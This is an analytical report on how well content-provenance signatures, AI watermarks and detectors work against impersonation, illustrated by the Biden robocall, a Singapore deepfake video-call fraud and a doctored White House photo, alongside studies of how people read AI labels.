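C2PA's specification, version 2.2, requires every standard manifest to begin with one of two actions. Software that makes a new file, including an AI generator, must record "created" and give a source type, while software that opens an existing file must record "opened" and can omit the source type. C2PA's July 2026 guide, which refers to version 2.4, keeps the compulsory first action. C2PA also calls for a newly generated AI file to have a source type that indicates generative AI.

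| Situation | Must the new manifest disclose AI? |
|---|---|
| An AI generator signs its own output | Yes |
| An editor opens an AI picture that still has its manifest | Not again, but it must link to the picture as an ingredient, whose manifest contains the AI value |
| An editor opens an AI picture that has lost its manifest | No |
| An editor uses AI to change an existing picture | Yes, in the record of the change or of an ingredient |

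The statement is therefore correct for a picture that has lost its manifest. The editing program may have no information showing that a model made the picture, and labelling is optional even if it does. Version 2.2 also allows, but does not require, the program to use a watermark to find the lost manifest and attach it to the new record.

The misleading manifest in the experiment does not seem to follow these rules. *Writing assertions and actions*, a developer guide from the Content Authenticity Initiative, also states that every manifest must start with "opened" or "created", but the only action in the printed manifest is "edited". All 500 misleading manifests still passed as valid, so either the signing software added a first action that the printed excerpt omits, or the checking software did not enforce the rule.

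Enforcing it would catch badly formed manifests but not lies, since a dishonest signer could write "created" and give a camera as the source. Nemecek and colleagues suggest requiring software to look for watermarks before it signs, which would catch some of these cases. But that would give many more people access to detectors, and Young and colleagues warn that attackers can use a public detector's results to learn how to defeat the watermark.

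### When a genuine camera signs the wrong picture

Young and colleagues use the term *reversal attack* for making AI content look authentic or authentic content look synthetic. In one of their scenarios, an attacker uses a certificate stolen from someone's device to sign an AI-generated image as a camera photograph. The signature passes until someone reports the theft and the checking tools stop accepting the certificate.

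How hard this is depends on where the signing happens. A cloud service can keep both the key and the signing program away from its users. The owner of a personal computer can usually change any program on it, including the one that signs. Special hardware can stop the owner from copying the key, but does little to stop another program on the same computer from using it. Phones are better protected because they can report whether the signing program is running unmodified. Since version 2.3 of the standard, a certificate can reflect how secure the signing environment is, although Young and colleagues found no guidance yet on how to show this to viewers.

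A fault in Nikon's Z6 III camera had a similar effect without a stolen key or a failure in the cryptography. Nikon added C2PA signing to the camera in a software update on 27 August 2025 and presented it as protection against falsified images. According to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*, a user, Adam Horshack, showed in early September that the camera's multiple-exposure feature could make it sign an image taken by a different camera.

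A joint check would not have exposed this fault, because the other camera's picture was an ordinary photograph with no AI watermark to contradict the signature.

Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service, according to the customer notice reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*. Nikon then revoked every certificate it had issued for the service. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that the credentials on the affected images no longer proved where the images came from. The affected images included photographs by people who had used the camera properly. C2PA notes that signed timestamps let an authority revoke only some of a certificate's signatures, such as those made after a theft. That would not have helped Nikon's customers,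 because the fault had existed since the service began.

Revoking a certificate also works only if verification tools check for revocation. In PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (late September 2025), Horshack explained that the available tools did not do this by default. Horshack's test images correctly failed only after someone overrode that setting. A newsroom using the default settings could therefore have accepted a faulty image after Nikon had revoked the certificate.

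### When real footage gets an AI mark

Young and colleagues describe how an attacker could make a genuine photograph look fake by using an AI tool to change an unimportant detail. The tool adds a watermark and correctly signs a record of the change. A checker that reads only the watermark might then report that the picture is AI-generated or modified, and the attacker can use that report to discredit the whole scene.

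Suppose the photograph shows a police officer striking a protester, and the AI tool altered only a patch of sky. The mark is accurate, since AI did change the picture, but it has no bearing on whether the officer struck anyone. Young and colleagues recommend showing viewers the region that changed and, where possible, a thumbnail of the original. A viewer could then see that the officer and the protester were in the picture before the edit.

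An attacker might also forge a watermark on footage that AI never touched. The Pixel Seal experiment shows why this is plausible, because the researchers added the watermark themselves after the image model had finished the picture, and the same software can mark a photograph. Nemecek and colleagues also cite research in which attackers transferred watermarks from one image to another using open-source systems. A watermark should be harder to forge if the provider keeps its key secret, but an attacker could still get a real photograph watermarked by sending it through the provider's own editing tool.

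If someone forged an AI watermark on a signed news photograph without breaking its credential, the joint check would label the photograph an authenticated fake. But changing the pixels would break the hard binding, so the attacker would also have to get the altered file signed again. The original would still pass under the photographer's or newsroom's signature, so they could use it to answer the accusation.

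An attacker can also try to discredit authentic content without altering it. The attacker asks a model to generate a close imitation, which a detector correctly identifies as AI, and then presents that result as evidence against the original. Young and colleagues argue that only a digital signature on the original protects dependably against such accusations. They describe these attacks as feasible but document no case of someone forging an AI watermark on real footage. They do say that people increasingly use detector results to dismiss authentic content.

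### Microsoft's case for showing less

To reduce confusion, Young and colleagues recommend that public checking tools consider showing only high-confidence results. They examined 60 combinations of results from manifests, watermarks and fingerprints, which are hashes that tolerate small changes to a file. Twenty combinations gave high confidence, and all of them came down to two situations:

- The file has a valid manifest from a signer on the trust list, and its hash matches.
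- The file has a watermark that leads to a stored manifest, and the hash in that manifest matches the file.

Under this proposal, a watermark alone would not be enough to show the public a result. If a social media site recompresses an AI-generated image, the watermark may survive, but the hash will no longer match. The public would then see no result, though forensic investigators could still see the watermark. The same rule would keep real footage with a forged watermark from being publicly labeled "AI-generated."

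A fake signed with a trusted certificate would pass Microsoft's procedure, because a checker that finds a valid, matching manifest can stop there without looking for a watermark. "High confidence" means that the file and the signer's statements are unchanged, and a false statement can meet that standard. Young and colleagues say they can also affirm that the statements are accurate when Microsoft is the signer and the file was both generated and signed online. That assurance does not extend to every program on the trust list.

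Microsoft's threshold is therefore a good one for telling the public that a record is intact, but it does little to justify hiding a watermark that contradicts the record, because the watermark may be the only sign that something is wrong.

### Separate verdicts for one file

A checking tool can avoid these errors by reporting the issuer, the file's integrity and the use of AI separately, and by showing any conflict between the signals. Suppose a newsroom receives a picture of a flooded hospital, apparently from the health ministry. A photo-editing program on the trust list has signed the file. Its manifest records that someone opened and cropped an existing picture, but contains no source type or identity assertion. A detector finds an AI provider's watermark.

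| Question | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Who issued it? | The only signature belongs to the photo editor's maker | Unknown |
| Has it changed since signing? | The hash matches and the signature is valid | No |
| Did AI generate or change it? | The manifest records only a crop, but the picture has an AI watermark | Conflict: AI was probably involved, but its role is unclear |

A "verified" badge alone would encourage the newsroom to trust a picture the ministry may never have seen. Showing only an "AI-generated" label would be just as risky, because someone may have used AI to remove a lamp post from a real photograph.

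To investigate the conflict, the newsroom can check whether the watermark contains an identifier, which may lead to an earlier manifest that the AI provider stored. C2PA describes a similar use of watermarks, in which a news producer finds that a video of supposedly recent unrest has an older manifest under another person's name. For the hospital picture, the stored manifest might show that a model generated the whole scene from a prompt, or that it changed one corner of a photograph. If the provider kept no manifest, the newsroom can ask the ministry for the original file.

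Each verdict can change without affecting the others. If the ministry added an identity assertion covering the file, that would identify the issuer but would not resolve the conflict over AI. If someone painted over the hospital's name after signing, the integrity check would fail and the tool should stop presenting the manifest as a description of the picture, but the watermark might still be readable.

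The main objection to showing several verdicts is that they will confuse people. Someone scrolling through a news feed wants to know whether to believe a picture, and cannot tell from "issuer unknown, file intact, AI evidence conflicting." Nemecek and colleagues leave designing a display for such conflicts to future work, so their perfect score does not measure whether viewers would understand one.

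A notice should not call a picture fake merely because its signals conflict, since most conflicts could come from genuine photographs. As an invented example, suppose a platform checks a million signed pictures, of which 100 are AI-generated fakes with misleading manifests. Suppose also that one in every 1,000 of the genuine photographs has an AI watermark from a minor retouch that its manifest does not mention. The platform would show about 1,100 conflict notices, and only about 9% of them would be on fakes.

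The objection is a good reason to keep the display short, but not to merge the verdicts. A news feed could show the issuer's name when a signature proves it and add "conflicting evidence about AI" when necessary, with the details one click away. If a platform used a single badge for the hospital picture, either "verified" or "AI-generated" would hide half of the results.

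## Impersonation and undisclosed AI use: what each check would have caught

The newsroom with the hospital picture had a file to examine and time to ask questions. Most people targeted by an impostor have only a voice on the phone, a message in an app or a post in a feed. In several well-documented cases, the message passed an existing check. A phone company vouched for a number that the caller had no right to use, and an altered photograph came from the White House's real account.

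### The New Hampshire robocall

On the evening of 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which a voice that sounded like President Biden's told them to save their vote for November and said that voting on Tuesday would only help Republicans. The caller ID showed a local number belonging to a former chair of the state Democratic Party, who was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden.

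Neither Biden nor the number's owner had anything to do with the call. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script, and the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) describes how he arranged the rest. Kramer emailed the script to an acquaintance at 8:57 one morning and had two versions of the recording by 10:13, made with ElevenLabs voice-cloning software. His father paid the acquaintance $150. Kramer found the stolen number in federal campaign finance filings and chose it because people in New Hampshire are more likely to answer a local call. He then hired Voice Broadcasting, which placed 9,581 calls. With Kramer's permission, the company added a final sentence, not in the cloned voice, telling people to ring the same stolen number if they wanted no more calls.

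The check that applied to these calls was the carrier's attestation, its signed grade for the caller's right to use a number. Lingo Telecom put 3,978 of the calls onto the network and gave every one an A, the highest grade. FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) explains that Lingo had little basis for those grades. Its customer was Life Corp., a company related to Voice Broadcasting, which used Life's equipment. Lingo did not deal with Voice Broadcasting or Kramer. It gave an A to all of Life's calls because Life had completed a one-page form in July 2021, certifying that it would identify its own customers and had a verified association with the numbers they used.

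Lingo first told the FCC that a switch had "inadvertently" signed the calls with an A, and later argued that it had verified the number through its contract with Life. It also disclosed that it had given an A to 13,235 calls from Life showing the same number, but too late for the FCC to check the figure before proposing a fine.

Lingo should have given the calls a B, because it knew its customer but not whether that customer was allowed to use the number. The FCC argues that the A Lingo gave instead made other carriers less likely to block the calls or flag them as suspicious. A B might not have changed much, because many legitimate business calls get one. Asking Life for evidence about this number would have been more effective. Under its settlement with the FCC, Lingo may now give an A only when it supplied the number itself, according to Mintz (2024), a law firm's regulatory update. That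 rule would have prevented Kramer's calls from getting an A, but it also denies one to honest customers who got their numbers elsewhere.

No check for AI ran during the calls. Pindrop, a voice-security company, analysed the recording within days and found a 99% likelihood that ElevenLabs' system had made it. Free tools did much worse when the fact-checking site PolitiFact obtained the recording from the state's attorney general and tried four of them (Tuquero, 2024, *AI-generated audio deepfakes are increasing*).

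| Tool | Result for the fake Biden recording |
|---|---|
| ElevenLabs' own classifier | 2% probability that ElevenLabs made it |
| AI or Not | "Likely human" |
| PlayHT | Error message |
| DeepFake-O-Meter | 69.7% likelihood of AI |

Pindrop got 84% from the same ElevenLabs classifier, possibly because it had a different copy of the file. Siwei Lyu, whose laboratory built DeepFake-O-Meter, told Tuquero that compression can destroy the features detectors look for. The scores come from early 2024 tools and are weak evidence of how well the best detectors work now, but phone lines still compress speech.

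Calling back the displayed number was the check that worked that night. At about 6:17 p.m. a man rang the number on his screen and reached its owner, who had not called him. By 8 p.m. the owner had received ten more calls, including one from a woman who said she had heard from President Biden. Spoofing changes the number the recipient sees but does not redirect calls to that number, so anyone who rang back could discover that the caller ID was false. The owner spent that evening and the next day correcting the story for as many people as possible.

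### Penalties for a false number, and a ruling on AI voices

Investigators traced the spoofed call through the phone companies in about two weeks, although Kramer had told the acquaintance that nobody could trace one. An industry group that follows illegal calls back through the network identified Lingo, Lingo identified Life, and Life identified Voice Broadcasting and its client, Kramer, in reply to an FCC subpoena on 7 February.

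ElevenLabs traced the recording to the user who had created it and suspended the account, a person familiar with the matter told Fortune (2024). That user was Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician. Kramer has said Carpenter did not know how he would use the recording. The public learned of Kramer's role on 23 February, when Carpenter spoke to reporters. Evidence about which model made the voice therefore identified the person who used the model, while the phone records identified Kramer as the issuer.

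Both FCC penalties were for false information about the caller. The agency fined Kramer $6 million under the Truth in Caller ID Act, which forbids sending misleading caller ID with intent to defraud or cause harm. It verified 3,000 of the calls, charged $1,000 for each and doubled the total because the conduct was so serious. A violation does not depend on what the caller says, so Kramer could have faced the same charge if he had hired a human impressionist. The FCC used the cloned voice as evidence of an intent to deceive. It proposed a $2 million fine for Lingo's false attestations and settled for $1 million.

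Kramer never answered the FCC's charges and says he will not pay the fine. Ramer (2025), in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, reports that the jury also cleared him of 11 charges of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate. His lawyers argued that the recording never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary. But an origin claim can be effective without being explicit, since a familiar voice and the word "malarkey" were enough to convince the woman who rang back. In a civil case, a judge ordered Kramer to pay $7,500 to each of three voters and banned him from similar conduct nationwide. Associated Press' *Political Consultant Defies Court Order in Lawsuit Over AI Robocalls* reports that he refused to pay that as well.

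The FCC's *Declaratory Ruling* (2024), released 18 days after the robocall, separately confirmed that an AI-generated voice counts as an "artificial" voice under a 1991 law on unwanted calls. Callers who use one need the recipient's prior consent, except in emergencies or where certain exemptions apply. They must also state at the start of the recording who is responsible for the call.

The ruling applies because of how the voice was made, but it requires the call to identify the issuer. A caller who opens with "This is a message from First Bank" meets that requirement without mentioning AI. For the New Hampshire call, the issuer's name would have been more useful to listeners than an AI notice. Commissioner Geoffrey Starks, in a statement published by the FCC (2024), asked who would have listened to Steve Kramer. An AI notice would probably have made many voters suspicious too, but if they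 knew only that the voice was synthetic, they could not have ruled out that the candidate's own campaign had cloned it with permission.

### The Singapore video call

The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Scams Involving The Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026) describes a scam that began in May 2026, when a man in Singapore received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Wong Hong Kuan, the Secretary to the Cabinet. The message invited him to a meeting with Prime Minister Lawrence Wong. A later email asked for urgent funding connected with the situation in the Strait of Hormuz. It came with a letter of guarantee bearing the prime minister's signature and promising repayment within 15 business days. The man signed a non-disclosure agreement, joined a Zoom call and later transferred at least S$4.9 million (about US$3.8 million). On 14 May he contacted the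 real Secretary to the Cabinet and learned that all of it was fake.

The Singapore Police Force obtained footage of the call and described it two days later in *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026). The meeting appeared to include Singapore's president, the Canadian foreign minister, and representatives of Singapore's central bank and the investment company BlackRock. The fake officials gave a briefing about the strait, and the fake prime minister closed by acknowledging the victim's attendance. Afterwards, a scammer posing as a lawyer contacted the victim separately and persuaded him to send the money.

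Every origin claim in the scheme was false, and none of the channels verified its users' identities. The email address ended in proton.me, the domain of a public email service. A domain check would normally pass, because it confirms only that Proton's servers sent the email. The visible domain was still a useful clue, since a cabinet secretary has little reason to use a free email account to request millions. Singapore's registry of sender names covers SMS but not WhatsApp, where anyone can copy a profile photo. Zoom lets participants type their own names.

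*Southeast Asia's scammers' new disguise* (Beltran, 2026) describes the call as an entire fabricated summit. The speakers' lips did not match their words, all the speech came through one account, and the background was distorted around a partly hidden Zoom logo. The police concluded that the scammers had laid false speech over pre-recorded video and used AI to alter some portions, apparently a simpler method than generating live deepfakes of a whole group. Investigators could replay the footage, but someone watching it once, in what seemed to be a meeting with a head of government, might easily have blamed the mismatch between lips and words on a bad connection.

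A reliable AI notice on the Zoom window would have given the victim a reason to stop. It would not have covered the WhatsApp message, the email or the lawyer, all of which a person can produce without AI. Contacting the Secretary to the Cabinet before the first transfer would have exposed the scheme, however good the video was. The scammers seem to have chosen business people who had dealt with officials before, so some targets probably had a real contact to ask. They would have needed to use that contact instead of the number on the message, because a reply on WhatsApp would have gone to the scammers. In New Hampshire, by contrast, calling back the displayed number reached its true owner.

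The police also offer a rule that people can apply without identifying the sender or recognising AI. Singapore's officials never use email or phone calls to ask people to transfer money, and the police added video calls to the rule in their second notice. The funding request in the email broke this rule. The rule does not clearly cover the lawyer's request, because a private lawyer is not a government official, and the scammers may have introduced one partly for that reason.

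### Cloned officials in the United States and Mexico

The FBI warned in May 2025 that people posing as senior US officials had been sending text messages and AI-generated voice messages since April. Many of the recipients were current or former officials, or people who knew them. The senders tried to build rapport and then sent a malicious link, supposedly to continue the conversation on another app. The FBI warned again in December 2025, dating such activity back to 2023.

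According to a State Department cable of July 2025, an impostor posing as Secretary of State Marco Rubio contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two people on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The account's display name was "Marco.Rubio@state.gov". Signal users can type any display name, so the name didn't prove who the sender was, although it looked like an email address with a domain that an email system would check.

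Signal's encryption protects a conversation between two accounts but does not show who opened them. Users can compare a "safety number", a code derived from both accounts' keys, but this helps only if they do so in person or through a channel they already trust. A foreign minister's staff could also check the sender's identity by calling the State Department. An AI notice might have warned the people who received voicemails, but it would not have covered a text that the impostor typed. The FBI advised verifying the sender's identity independently before responding.

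Mexico's security ministry announced on 8 October 2026 that it had arrested the former treasurer of the state of Michoacán, his wife, his children and a bodyguard. The authorities suspect them of extorting judges, governors and employees of the presidency by cloning their voices, according to *Mexico busts extortion network that used AI to clone VIP voices* (AFP, in Jamaica Observer, 2026). A court has yet to test these allegations.

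The useful check against extortion by voice cloning depends on how the extortionist uses the clone. If a caller imitates a governor to demand money from a contractor, the contractor can expose the fraud by calling the governor's office. If the extortionist instead threatens to publish a fake recording of the governor taking a bribe, the governor already knows it is fake but needs evidence that will persuade everyone else. A watermark or a convincing detector result could provide that evidence, so an AI mark may be more useful to the person whose voice was cloned than to the person who answers the phone.

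### A hijacked account at the SEC

On 9 January 2024, someone who had taken control of the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) verified X account posted that the agency had approved exchange-traded funds holding bitcoin. Investors had been waiting for that decision, and the price of bitcoin rose by more than $1,000. It fell by more than $2,000 after the SEC regained control of the account and disowned the post.

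The group behind the post got into the SEC's X account through the phone number linked to it, which did not require an AI model. One member, Eric Council Jr., used a fake identity card to get a replacement SIM card for that number, so the group could receive the codes for resetting the password. Two-step login would have been another obstacle, but X had disabled it the previous July at the request of SEC staff, who were having trouble logging in. In May 2025 a court sentenced Council to 14 months in prison.

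X's badge correctly showed that the account belonged to the SEC, but not that someone else was using it. An AI label would not have caught a few sentences typed by a person. If the SEC had signed its posts with a key stored away from the account, the missing signature would have shown readers that the post was not the SEC's, provided they knew to expect one. A trader could also have looked for the formal order on the SEC's website.

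The SEC did approve the funds the next day. The fake announcement was wrong by about a day, but the SEC had not issued it.

Equally ordinary methods can cause larger losses. Fintech News Singapore reports that around the time of the police advisory about the fake prime minister, two cases of business email compromise against companies in Singapore involved a total of over US$40 million, more than ten times the loss from the Zoom call. Such fraud can succeed with a believable email and a new bank account number, so a finance department could not treat the absence of AI marks as evidence that an email is genuine.

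### The White House photograph

On 22 January 2026 federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, over a protest that disrupted a church service in Minnesota. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem posted a photograph in which Levy Armstrong looked composed as an officer led her away. About half an hour later the White House's official X account posted an image of the same scene in which she was sobbing. The caption called her a "far-left agitator".

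The White House did issue the post, so the origin claim was true, but the picture misrepresented the arrest. Brook and Raza (2026), in *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images*, describe a video of more than seven minutes that Levy Armstrong's husband filmed. It shows agents handcuffing her and leading her to a vehicle, and she never appears to cry.

An issuer check could only have made the picture more believable. X correctly displayed the White House's account. If the White House had also signed the altered file with an identity assertion, the signature would have been valid, and every tool that recognised its certificate would have shown the right name.

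The relevant check, for AI use, gave inconsistent results. Journalists at the Intercept, a news site, ran the picture through Google's detector for its SynthID watermark. The detector first reported that Google AI had altered the photo. After publication, the journalists ran more tests at Google's request, and in one of them the detector described the image of the person crying as authentic. According to the Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026), a Google spokesperson said the company was trying to understand the discrepancy, but did not answer repeated questions about it.

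A watermark detector cannot establish that a photograph is "authentic", because an image without a SynthID mark could still have been altered with another company's model or edited by hand. The evidence that someone changed the photograph did not depend on SynthID. Noem's version was already online, the two pictures showed the same moment, and the husband's video and a lawyer who had been present both contradicted the tears. The evidence that the alteration involved AI is weaker because it relies more heavily on a detector that gave contradictory results.

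A label reading "edited with AI" would have helped, but the same label could describe a photograph in which someone had sharpened the background. Readers needed to know that the edit had changed the facial expression of a person under arrest, which a side-by-side comparison with Noem's picture showed. A Content Credential could show something similar if it linked to the original and marked the edited region, but the White House would have had to keep it attached. If a staff member had painted the tears by hand, the picture would have been just as misleading, but there would have been no AI use to disclose.

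The White House did not apologise for the picture. When the Intercept asked about it, a spokesperson pointed to a post by Kaelan Dorr, the deputy communications director, that ended "The memes will continue." In *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (Huamani, 2026), the Republican consultant Zach Henry argues that people who spend a lot of time online would instantly recognise the picture as a meme, although their grandparents might not. David Rand of Cornell University thinks calling it a meme is an attempt to pass it off as a joke, like the administration's earlier cartoons. Viewers can see that a cartoon is not a photograph, but this was a realistic picture of a real arrest, and nothing indicated that it had been altered.

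### The cases against the two checks

A perfect issuer check would identify the person who sent each message, not just the account or number it came from. A perfect AI label would mark everything a model made or changed. Neither was available in these cases, but by comparing what they would have shown, we can separate the limits of issuer checks and AI labels in principle from the faults of today's tools.

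| Case | What the available check showed | Perfect issuer check | Perfect AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire robocall | Lingo's A grade wrongly vouched for the number | Flags the call | Flags the voice |
| Fake Singapore prime minister | The email address ended in proton.me | Flags every message in the scheme | Flags the altered video, but not anything typed by hand |
| Fake US officials | Signal showed a name that the impostor had typed | Flags texts and voicemails | Flags cloned voicemails only |
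| Cloned voices in Mexico (alleged) | Not publicly established | Flags calls made in an official's name | Flags the voice, and could help clear the official |
| Hijacked SEC account | X correctly identified the account | Flags the post | Shows nothing if a person typed the post |
| White House photograph | X correctly identified the account, and SynthID gave conflicting results | Passes the post | Flags the picture if AI altered it, but not what the change means |

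### Whether AI marks make impersonation harder

Supporters of AI marks can reasonably reply that perfect issuer checks are a long way off for most calls and apps, and that cloning has made convincing impersonation much cheaper in the meantime. Carpenter said the fake Biden recording took less than 20 minutes and cost $1 to make. Kramer paid $150 for it, or about 1.6 cents for each of the 9,581 calls. If every mainstream tool marked its output, offenders would have to find a less convenient tool or accept a greater risk of being traced.

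A provider's marks could deter some people, such as a prankster or a hurried campaign worker, even if the public can't read them, because the provider can check a suspicious recording itself and close the account. Kramer wanted a recording within a day and got it from an acquaintance who used a commercial service under an account that the company could identify.

Cost matters less to someone who expects to steal millions. As an invented example, suppose a gang makes fake video calls to 1,000 business people and only one pays, sending S$4.9 million. The gang earns an average of S$4,900 per call. If AI marks led it to spend an extra S$100 per call on unmarked software, it would still keep 98% of that income. To put such a gang out of business, marks would have to make the fraud fail much more often.

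Impersonators also have alternatives to voice cloning. In a statement attached to the AI voice ruling, Starks argued that the technology had made fake robocalls more believable, but he also cited an FCC fine of more than $5 million over a voter suppression scheme from 2020, when voice clones were much harder to get. Cheap cloning adds to an old problem, and removing it would make faking a president's voice more expensive again without affecting impostors who rely on a typed message and a stolen logo.

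Offenders can also choose tools that add no mark. Soon after the robocall, Pindrop's chief executive, Vijay Balasubramaniyan, told Biometric Update that future attackers would probably use an AI system other than ElevenLabs. Someone who runs an open model on a private computer can avoid marks and has no account for a company to suspend. Professional criminals are the most likely to do this, so marks would mostly flag content from amateurs and honest users.

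Live calls are harder to check because the recipient, such as a voter listening to a robocall, has to make a decision before anyone can analyse a recording. A phone could in principle check the audio for a watermark and show a warning, but the watermark would have to survive compression and background noise, and the phone would need a detector for every AI provider's system. The warning would also appear for legitimate synthetic voices, which businesses and government agencies have used on their phone lines for years.

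When scammers play clips on a video call, Zoom turns their feed into a new stream, which loses any signed record attached to the original clips. A watermark in the pixels might survive, and Zoom could check for one without the victim doing anything. This check would be worth trying against gangs that reuse clips from mainstream generators. A gang could still switch to software that doesn't add watermarks, or play genuine footage of a minister's speech with a human impressionist's voice over it.

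Live contact lets the recipient ask an unexpected question, an advantage that a reader looking at a file lacks. The Singapore scammers appear to have played prepared speech through a single account, so a detailed question for the "prime minister" might have gone unanswered. This defence is fragile, because a scammer could answer in real time using the voice-conversion software Tuquero describes, which makes one speaker sound like another while keeping the original emotion and breathing. The host could also cut the question short and blame the prime minister's schedule. Ending the call and contacting the official's office through an independently known number works in both cases because the recipient does not have to judge the voice.

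## How people read issuer marks and AI labels

People scrolling past a picture usually rely on what the platform displays beside it to judge where it came from. Platforms often display nothing, even when the file arrived with a signed record or a watermark. When an AI label appears, many people treat it as a hint about whether the post is true. There is much less evidence on how they read an issuer's name.

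### How often platforms show an AI label

In the newest audit, *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues posted 17 images and videos from ten AI tools to Instagram, TikTok and X on 21 September 2026. They also posted the eight videos to YouTube. Fifteen of the 17 files contained a machine-readable sign of AI, such as a Content Credential or a watermark. A day later, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%).

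In March 2026 the news site Indicator reported a similar test with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools.

| Platform | Labelled in September 2026 | Labelled in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 (82%) | 15 of 105 (14%) |
| LinkedIn | Not in the test | 67% |
| Pinterest | Not in the test | 67% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 (59%) | About a third |
| X | 7 of 17 (41%) | Not in the test |
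| YouTube | 5 of 8 (63%) | About half |

Instagram has probably improved, since in September it labelled all five files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. But that test was small and used one account on each platform, and Indicator found that the result also depended on the device used for uploading. In Indicator's first audit, in October 2025, five platforms labelled 169 of 516 posts (33%).

These tests are all easier than real life, because the researchers wanted the platforms to find the marks. Indicator also found that cropping an AI video, or saving it on a laptop before uploading it, stripped the metadata that many platforms look for.

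Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 400 of other people's posts that came up in searches for words such as "war" and "police". They identified 43 realistic fakes, of which only 14 (33%) had a platform's AI label. The labelled share of all fakes could be higher or lower, because reviewers can count only the fakes they recognise. Five other posts in the sample had an AI label although the reviewers found no clear sign of AI in them.

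A label can also be hard to find. Across the 10,722 posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues collected, 60% of Instagram's AI labels and 82% of YouTube's were directly visible. The rest were in the post's description, one or two clicks away.

Platforms also remove the evidence behind the label. When the researchers downloaded their own posts, most of the original marks were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's checking tools could still read. Only TikTok consistently attached a new signed record of its own AI label. If a health ministry posted a signed poster on a platform that strips manifests, the poster would lose both the ministry's identity assertion and the AI value. The audits counted only AI labels, so they do not show how often platforms display an issuer's name.

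Wrong labels are difficult to correct. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) surveyed 40 platforms' policies from spring 2025 and found that only Pinterest and Vimeo let people appeal when a platform had labelled human-made work as AI (cited in *Drowning in AI Slop*). YouTube has since let creators remove labels that its new detection system adds, but not labels based on more reliable signals.

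### Whether an AI label lowers belief in true messages

Most experiments find that an AI label slightly reduces readers' trust. In an early experiment with news headlines, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that the label reduced trust even in headlines that were true or written by people (summarised in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025). Readers assumed that AI had written the whole text.

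Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, repeated the test on a better sample. They drew 3,861 British adults at random from a panel built from postal addresses, whereas most such studies use volunteers from online survey sites. Everyone read an article about universal basic income on a page designed to look like BBC News. For half, the article ended with the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence" and an AI icon.

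The notice lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale. It also slightly reduced interest in the policy but did not change support for it or general worry about misinformation.

Familiarity with AI seems to reduce the effect. Before reading the article, half the participants saw a short explanation of generative AI and its use in journalism. The results imply that the notice lowered the article's score by about 0.24 points among people who had not seen the explanation and by only about 0.08 among those who had. The survey took place in mid-2024, when 53% of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI, so the same notice might have less effect now.

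*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people who judged political news posts. Labels on AI-generated images made the images seem less authentic, as intended, but also made people less willing to believe and share posts whose claims were true.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested labels by asking 1,354 participants from the United States and the EU to judge whether the claims in social media posts were true. The posts covered every combination of true or false claims and real or AI-generated pictures. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels, and a third saw some wrong ones.

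| Post | Effect of having labels in the feed |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI picture | More people judged it correctly |
| True claim, AI picture | Fewer people judged it correctly |
| False claim, real picture | Fewer people judged it correctly |
| True claim, real picture | No clear difference |

Participants treated the label as a verdict on the claim. The benefit was also small. When a false claim came with an AI picture, people judged the claim correctly 84.9% of the time if the picture was labeled and 82.1% if it was not.

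To measure the overall effect, the researchers calculated how well people could tell true claims from false ones:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *H* is the share of true claims that a person accepts, *F* is the share of false claims that the person accepts, and *z* converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who guesses has a *d′* of 0. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. Given how cautious the participants were, that is roughly the difference between accepting 41% of true claims and 24% of false ones, and accepting 40% and 25%. The difference only just reached statistical significance, so it is better evidence that labels failed to help than that they did harm.

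These posts were also slightly artificial. The researchers could not find enough true claims with AI pictures, so they rewrote the captions of false posts to make them true.

Not every study finds this confusion. *It Works When It Works* describes two online experiments with political images, in which AI labels made people think that humans had played less part in creating an image, whether or not AI had made it. The labels did not change whether people thought the content was true. But when Lin and Zhang had 433 people read short science texts, an AI notice made correct texts less credible and false ones more credible, according to a press release about the study, *AI disclosure labels may do more harm than good* (2026). These differences suggest that the effect depends on the topic, the label and the question researchers ask. The two largest studies both found a loss of belief in accurate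 or true material, so some loss is the safer assumption for an institution planning to label its messages.

### What happens to posts without a label

If a platform labels a third of AI pictures, people may assume that the unlabeled ones are real. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested this in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* with 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. Each person saw 12 posts, six with real photographs and six with AI-generated or AI-altered pictures, and rated whether the events had happened. In two of the three groups, three of the six AI pictures had a label.

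An "AI-generated" label lowered a picture's rating by 0.091 on a scale from 0 to 1. People who had seen a label rated unlabelled pictures 0.019 higher, about a fifth as large a change. The increase was clear for real photographs (0.024) but smaller and not statistically significant for unlabelled AI pictures (0.011). At least part of the effect was therefore useful, because people became more willing to believe authentic pictures.

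These figures allow a rough estimate of when partial labelling would backfire. If a platform labels a share *x* of its AI pictures, the average rating of all AI pictures changes by

0.019(1 − *x*) − 0.091*x*.

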